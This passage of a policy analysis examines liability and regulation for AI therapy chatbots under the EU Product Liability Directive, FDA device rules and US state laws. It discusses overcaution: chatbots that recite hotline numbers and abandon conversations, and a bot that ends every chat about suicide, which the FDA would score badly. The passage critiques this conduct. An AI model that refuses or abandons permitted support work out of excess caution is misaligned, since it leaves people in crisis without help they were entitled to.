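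The Directive applies to products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, including, according to its introduction, products made for publicly funded services. A charity's helpline bot could therefore be subject to strict liability in Germany, unless the charity's work falls outside commercial activity. Free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a firm that builds it into a commercial app is liable for its defects and would have nobody to share the compensation costs with.

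### Objections from industry and from Parliament

German business groups mostly think the Directive goes too far. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) criticises the extension of liability to software in its lobbying register entry, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), but welcomes Germany's decision not to add stricter national rules. The insurers' association, GDV, argues that the Directive shifts the balance too far against manufacturers. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, pointed to the added burden on manufacturers, especially those that make components.

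The objection has some force for the firm in Leipzig, which could owe €150,000 for a fault in weights it can't inspect. But if neither company were liable, the user would bear the cost, and the user knows less about the model than either company and had no part in choosing it. The unfairness to the firm comes mainly from the API contract, and legislators could fix that without taking anything from the user.

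To protect trade secrets, DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, wanted a procedure that would let companies show sensitive evidence to the court in private. It warned that without one, companies would have to ask whether their know-how was still safe in Germany. The concern is reasonable for an AI company, whose model weights may be worth billions, but a case about a harmful reply rarely requires the weights. The user needs the conversation log, the system prompt, the name of the model snapshot and the results of crisis tests, and a court can order the company to disclose these without the weights.

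Some members of the European Parliament think the law does not go far enough. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the political centre has split over whether to revive such rules. A Green member told the other side, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

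The comparison fits a therapy app that encourages suicide, but the Directive already covers that case, at least if a court accepts that the app's reply is more than information. A separate law would matter more for claims against the clinic. If the clinic gave the app to a patient it knew to be suicidal and then failed to check on her, she could sue it for negligence under existing German law, but the Directive's presumptions would not help her because the clinic did not make the app. Fault-based rules could also cover harms the Directive leaves out, such as discrimination by an app that sends some groups to a counsellor less often than others.

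## FDA review and US state laws for therapy apps

If the firm in Leipzig also sold its app in the United States, it would have to deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA decides whether an app is a device mainly by its intended use, whatever model it runs on. The same model can therefore be unregulated in a general chatbot but part of a medical device in an app that claims to treat depression.

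### How intended use makes an app a device

Federal law defines a device as, among other things, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that a company's claims and a product's design and distribution can all show its intended use. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk devices, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

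| Product built on the same model | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| General chatbot that some people use as a therapist | Not regulated as a device |
| App that helps healthy people relax | Not a device |
| App that gives patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping exercise each day | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| App that claims to treat depression | A device that needs FDA authorisation before sale |

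The company that sells the finished device must prove that the device is safe and effective. A company that supplies only a component, such as the model, does not have to follow the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers.

The FDA has three main routes to authorisation. Most makers use a 510(k), which requires them to show that their device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

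### The imaginary chatbot of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The example patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee thought such a device could bring therapy to people sooner, especially in rural areas. It wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, because drug use or a physical illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. The patient and clinician should agree in advance what to do if the symptoms got worse, and the app might have a single button for getting further help. Members doubted that waiting lists were a good comparison for trials of these devices, although the Tessa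 and Therabot trials had both used them. They also wanted the statistics to account for missed dangers.

The FDA then made the product riskier in steps. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the committee's response to each:

| Change to the product | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Sold without a prescription to people with a diagnosis | Only for mild depression, with evidence that it works as well as supervised use |
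| Also diagnoses depression in people no clinician has seen | Much riskier; current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest version for adults |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 or under | Needs large trials in young people and continuous oversight by clinicians |

In *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, Craven (2025) reported that panel members seemed shocked by the FDA's questions and were at times lost for words.

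None of the questions covered a foundation model (a general model that other companies build on) outside the device maker's control. Several members thought information about the model would be useful on the label. The committee had discussed the problem more fully in November 2024, when it accepted that a maker might struggle to provide error rates and stress tests for a device built on another company's model. It recommended that makers submit whatever they could learn about the model's training data, and monitor the device closely after launch if they knew little. That advice is realistic, but patients would encounter some of the faults before the maker found them.

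One member, Dr Clarkson, asked who would be responsible when an authorised device harmed someone. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, answered that it should mainly be the developer. That answer is clear for Therabot, but when an app runs on another company's model, "developer" could mean the company that made the app or the one that made the model. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily said that liability usually falls on deployers.

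Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against lawsuits. The strength of that defence depends on the type of authorisation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design, but a 510(k) clearance generally does not.

### No authorised AI therapist

The FDA has not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. In September 2026, the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app maker, found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list that month.

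Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disputes the wider claim. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, counts a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content. The product isn't a therapy app, so it doesn't change the answer for mental health.

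The FDA does authorise narrower software. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a prescription app that adults with schizophrenia use alongside outpatient care. According to Moen, the app has no conversational AI.

Some patients can still receive AI therapy with the FDA's permission. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices for conditions including depression and anxiety through a Medicare payment programme while they collect evidence. A clinician must supervise treatment, the device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and the FDA expects the company to apply for authorisation eventually. Companies may also ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

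Limbic, one of the first four participants, offers cognitive behavioural therapy in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The clinicians' oversight makes this arrangement more cautious than the committee's hypothetical chatbot, which patients would use alone at home. But a device for people with clinically significant depression can hardly be free of serious risk, so its safety depends heavily on those clinicians.

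### What the FDA asked in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public. The agency would judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency may consider an instruction just as directive when "talk to your doctor" is added.

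The FDA is considering tests modelled on the way doctors qualify. A device would first take a broad set of tests in the configuration patients would use, and then be tested in realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten abilities the tests might cover. One is recognising danger as a conversation develops, and the FDA would count both missed emergencies and needless escalation as errors. Another is staying within the device's purpose, where refusing too much also counts against it, so a therapy bot that ended every chat about suicide should score badly.

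The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes this because large studies can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. The exchange also has a scientific rationale, since testing before launch can easily miss rare failures. However, monitoring protects patients only if somebody can intervene quickly, as the clinicians in the Therabot trial could. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

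None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the public had until 19 October to comment and that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of responses. The agency plans separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

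### Bought-in software and the API model

Device makers have long used software they did not write, such as operating systems and databases. The FDA calls this off-the-shelf software. The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, uses the term "software of unknown provenance", which also covers older code without adequate development records. The device maker may use such software but must control the risks it creates.

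The table compares the main demands in the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software with what an app maker can do. The installed database is an ordinary program the maker runs on its own machines.

| What the device maker must do | Installed database | Model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the supplier and exact version | Easy | Possible if the provider offers a fixed snapshot |
| State what the software does in the device | Easy | Hard, because the model can reply to anything |
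| Test that it works there | Usually repeatable | Needs thousands of conversations, and replies vary |
| Review known faults | The supplier's list of bugs | Some are in system cards, but no list is complete |
| Keep the approved version in use | The maker keeps its copy | The provider can retire the model |
| For riskier devices, check how the supplier developed it | An audit may be possible | A small company is unlikely to get one |

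The first four are difficult but possible for an API model. The fifth is a more basic problem, because the maker doesn't have a copy of the weights. Under the FDA's guidance, the software may be unsuitable for the device if the maker can't audit the supplier and serious risks remain. This could easily be the case for a therapy app for suicidal patients.

Downloaded weights fit these rules much better because the app maker can freeze a copy, though it must then correct any faults itself. The rules may therefore favour a model that stays the same over one that its provider keeps improving.

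### Change plans agreed in advance

A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the company's answers. If Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it was retiring a Claude model, a therapy app built on that model would lose it at least a month before the FDA's target date, even if the company began its application that day and the replacement needed no testing.

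In a predetermined change control plan, a device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect patients. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can later make those changes without another submission.

The difficulty is that the maker would have to describe a replacement model that may not exist yet. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance. For an API model, a plan could specify the test instead of the model:

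1. The maker may switch to a newer model from the same provider.
2. The new version must pass the crisis tests that the FDA accepted for the old one, plus a fresh set that the provider has not seen.
3. Clinicians must read a sample of the first conversations after the switch.
4. If the new version fails, the maker must stop offering treatment and direct patients to a person.

The fourth condition is necessary because the old model may no longer be available to go back to. The FDA might still reject such a plan as too open-ended, since a new model could differ in ways the tests don't cover. But without a plan, the app would either suddenly stop working or switch models without permission.

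A plan can't govern changes that the maker doesn't know about. Innolitics reports that Question 24 in the FDA's paper concerns changes made by the model's developer rather than the device maker. In 2024 the consultancy suggested repeating a performance test every night to detect them. Lenz writes that the quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative AI device may get worse even when its design stays the same. Fixed weights don't drift by themselves, but the provider's server software and the way patients use the app can both change.

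The FDA has also suggested a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. A provider would send the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, known failures, test results and commitments to give notice of updates. With permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug regulators already use a similar arrangement for gel capsule makers.

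A master file would give the FDA a better basis for its review, but the app's designers still wouldn't know which faults to guard against. The provider should at least tell them about failures in crisis conversations, because that information protects patients and reveals little about how the model works. Providers also have little reason to submit a master file. A general chatbot earns money without one, and the FDA, in a passage that Innolitics quotes, refers to providers' "limited incentive to disclose". If large makers of therapy apps refused to buy models without a master file, some providers might reconsider.

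### Who carries the duty under state laws

States have passed their own laws in the meantime, most of them aimed at the company closest to the user.

| Law | Who carries the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | The operator of a companion chatbot | Have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and refer users at risk to a crisis service |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | The operator | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
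| Illinois therapy law, August 2025 | Anyone who offers therapy, and clinicians who use AI | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy |
| Nevada AB 406, 2025 | Companies that make AI systems available, and schools | Do not present AI as a professional provider of mental health care |
| Utah HB 452, 2025 | The supplier of a mental health chatbot | Disclose that it is AI, and limit the sale and sharing of users' information |

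Under SB 243, OpenAI is the operator when it offers a companion chatbot to Californians itself. If Lumen's makers offer one built on OpenAI's model, they have the operator's duty instead. The law doesn't require OpenAI to help them, for example by sharing test results or flagging dangerous messages.

California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Lumen would qualify whether its developer marketed it for therapy, wellness or friendship. The maths tutor probably wouldn't, although some of its pupils will be in crisis.

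Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* applies Miers and Yeh's warning about chatbots reciting hotline numbers and abandoning conversations to California's SB 243. The statute requires a referral, but it does not require the operator to end the conversation. The article also overstates the law by describing liability for any conversation later linked to harm. A user can sue over an injury that results from a violation, so an operator that follows an adequate protocol should have a defence. Companies worried about liability may still do more than the law requires.

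Illinois puts much more of the burden on clinicians. A therapist may use AI for paperwork and similar support but remains responsible for the result. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. A clinician must approve any treatment plan it drafts. An app company can't avoid the law by leaving clinicians out, because nobody may offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada's maximum is $15,000, according to TechInformed.

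The Illinois law could conflict with a future FDA decision. If the agency authorised the committee's hypothetical chatbot, the device would communicate therapeutically with patients, which Illinois prohibits. Federal law bars states from adding some requirements for medical devices, but states also license therapists and regulate what they do. A court would have to decide whether the Illinois law is a device requirement or a regulation of therapy practice.

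Utah's law comes closest to addressing inherited safeguards. It offers suppliers a legal defence if, among other steps, they document the foundation models and training data behind the chatbot. A company that uses an API can name the model but may know almost nothing about its training data.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law to override them.

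An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Lumen's makers still have to obey SB 243 unless Congress or a court intervenes. The order exempted child safety from the proposed federal law. That would protect California's special rules for minors better than its rules for adults or the Illinois therapy law.

A single national rule would help small companies, which now have to compare several definitions of a chatbot. But if Congress overrode the state laws before the FDA had a policy for wellness apps, an adult in crisis could lose the only specific protection that applied to the app.

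### Apps that call themselves wellness

The main weakness of regulation by intended use is that a developer can keep an app outside the FDA's device rules by marketing it for stress instead of depression, even if its users treat it as a therapist. The FDA acknowledges in its summary that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that it hasn't reviewed. In January 2026 the agency updated its guidance on wellness products, and MedTech Dive reports that it has loosened some restrictions on which digital tools qualify.

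Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended the wellness category at the November meeting, arguing that Ash was low-risk under the current rules. He said the company repeatedly told users that it could not diagnose them and that they should also seek professional care. Yet about 1% of randomly sampled Ash conversations involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, which would be about 100 a day for a wellness app with 10,000 daily conversations. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the same meeting that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

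The FDA could look beyond an app's label without a new law, because its definition of intended use already includes a product's design. It could ask whether an app screens users for depression or recommends a personal course of treatment. Christian Espinosa, a device security consultant, told TechInformed that a disclaimer "will not save you" if the product behaves as though it is making clinical judgements. Checking for these functions would catch the most obvious cases, but a general conversation about sadness would still be hard to classify.

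Regulating every emotional support app as a medical device would go too far. The FDA's briefing mentions tens of thousands of mental health apps, while the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices by late 2025. It makes more sense to separate the duty to respond to a crisis from the claim to treat an illness, as California does. A wellness app would not need a clinical trial, but it would have to detect explicit danger, offer human help and publish how it tested both functions. An app that claimed to treat depression would have the same duties and would also need a trial.

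### Would strict rules push people to general chatbots?

Jacobson warned the committee against prescription-only rules while millions of people use unregulated language models. If a therapy app disappears, its users may turn to ChatGPT. Techdirt makes a broader version of this argument. It compares chatbots to social media, where it believes bans on discussing suicide moved people to places with less oversight.

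Many people who lose access to a therapy app would probably turn to a general chatbot, since these are cheap and already on their phones. Whether this harms them depends on the app they leave. People who lose a careful app may fare worse with a general chatbot, but some apps are no better than the commercial chatbots that failed about half of Moore and colleagues' tests. If 1,000 crisis conversations moved from an app that mishandled 50% of them to a general chatbot that mishandled 10%, there would be 400 fewer bad conversations. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a rule should remove bad apps and leave good ones available. The Illinois law can't do this because it bars AI from conducting therapy however well it performs.

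Researchers could measure the effect of the Illinois law by comparing the use of therapy apps there and in neighbouring states before and after August 2025. OpenAI already estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and it could publish those estimates by state, along with the number of conversations in which people seek therapy. If such conversations became more common in Illinois but not in Indiana or Wisconsin, the law probably moved people to ChatGPT. Clinicians could then rate a sample of conversations from volunteers in each state to see whether the people who moved were worse off.
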